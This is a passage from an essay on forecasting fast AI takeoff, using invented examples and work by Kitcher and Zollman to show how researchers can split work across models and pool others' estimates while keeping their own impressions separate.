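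- At 20%, emergency plans are worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 and research is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.
- At 10%, emergency plans are worth 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 and research is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

A forecaster who believes a fast takeoff is 20% likely should therefore work on emergency plans, even though she thinks they probably won't be needed. She doesn't have to persuade herself or anyone else that a fast takeoff is likely. If she acted on her independent impression of 10%, she would choose work she thinks is less useful.

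In his comment, Greenblatt separated probability from leverage in this way. He argued that most people should concentrate on short timelines, partly because he thought them likely enough, at even odds within five years, and partly because people can target their work better when the world has changed less. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that such work has special advantages but favoured a balanced portfolio, a disagreement that could remain even if the two men agreed on every probability.

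### Why a field needs people who pursue their own models

A single person can rarely work on every possibility, but a field can divide them up. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made the classic case for doing so in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined chemists with two methods for finding the structure of an important molecule, one more promising than the other. If every chemist uses the more promising method, the last few to join add almost nothing, and nobody tries the other method.

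Suppose ten researchers want a reliable model of takeoff, and exactly one of two approaches can produce it. They all give approach A a 70% chance of being the right one and approach B 30%. Each researcher working on the right approach has an independent 30% chance of success. If all ten work on A, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.7 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰), or 68%. If six work on A and four on B, the probability is 0.7 × (1 − 0.7⁶) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7⁴), or 85%.

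In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, simulated scientists who repeatedly chose between two options, saw how well their choice worked and shared the results with their neighbours. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results agreed sooner but more often settled on the worse option, because a run of bad luck could lead them all to abandon the better one. Zollman later found that stubborn scientists could protect a group from this mistake, but that groups with both stubborn scientists and poor communication could take far too long to agree. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that less communication mostly helps when the problem is hard, such as when the two options are nearly equally good.

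Takeoff is a hard problem, but Zollman's scientists could test their options repeatedly. Takeoff researchers can do that only for parts of the question, such as how quickly AI is improving at choosing experiments. For the rest, results won't correct the different approaches, but having a variety of them still keeps the field from relying entirely on one model that may be wrong.

Neither argument gives a researcher reason to believe that the approach she works on is right. The four researchers on approach B all think it is probably the wrong one, but they are right to work on it anyway. Drug companies similarly fund trials of drugs that will probably fail. A reader of *Dangers of deference* suggested that researchers should mostly defer about what is worth investigating. When someone they trust is confident of a surprising claim, this reader makes a note to look into it but doesn't adjust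 their own model to match.

This may be harder than it sounds. The essay says that acting on borrowed opinions is discouraging, and some people may need to believe in an approach to spend five years on it. Overconfidence can also help other people. If Emil had slightly overrated his research, he would have announced what it showed instead of tossing a coin when it conflicted with Dora's answer. Farah would then have known both findings, and the group's chance of being right would have risen from 75% to 81%. But Emil could have helped the group just as much without overrating his research, by telling them what he had found.

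### A routine for one estimate

The forecaster can now apply the whole process to one question, the probability that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year if no government slows it down.

Before she looks up anyone else's number, she writes down her independent impression, 10%, with the date and her main reasons. Then she collects five estimates (all invented for this example) and checks what each one measures and where it came from.

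| Source | Reported | What she learns by checking | Figure she uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modeller | 30% | Own model, same question | 30% |
| Blogger | 30% | Defers to the modeller | None, already counted |
| AI company researcher | 50% | Own reasoning, partly from unpublished results | 50% |
| Economist | 3% | Includes a 40% chance that governments prevent so fast a takeoff | 3% / 0.6 = 5% |
| Friend | 60% | Means a sudden doubling of world output | None, different question |

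She should trace her own sources too. If half the inputs in her spreadsheet came from the modeller's report, her 10% and his 30% are not fully independent, and anyone pooling them needs to know that. Suppose she finds she used only public data that he hadn't relied on.

That leaves four lines of reasoning, at 10%, 30%, 50% and 5%. With equal weights, an ordinary average gives 24% and an average of log-odds gives 18%. She has no strong reason to prefer either method, so she settles on 20%. Averaging all six original numbers without checking them would have given about 31%.

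Next, she records what moved her from 10% to 20%. Without the company researcher, the two averages would be 15% and 12%, so most of the move depends on one person whose evidence she hasn't seen. Someone who distrusts company staff will want to undo that person's influence on her estimate.

Finally, she publishes both numbers, each labelled in the sentence that states it so that people can quote them accurately: "My own reasoning gives 10%. After taking into account the views of a modeller, an economist and an AI company researcher, I believe 20%, and the company researcher's view accounts for most of the increase. Both figures assume that no government steps in."

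Suppose the company researcher lowers his estimate to 30% six months later. She changes that one entry, the averages fall to 19% and 15%, and she revises her 20% to 17%. Her 10% stays the same because she has learned nothing new about takeoff itself. Another forecaster who already counts the company researcher's opinion can use the 10% and ignore the revision.
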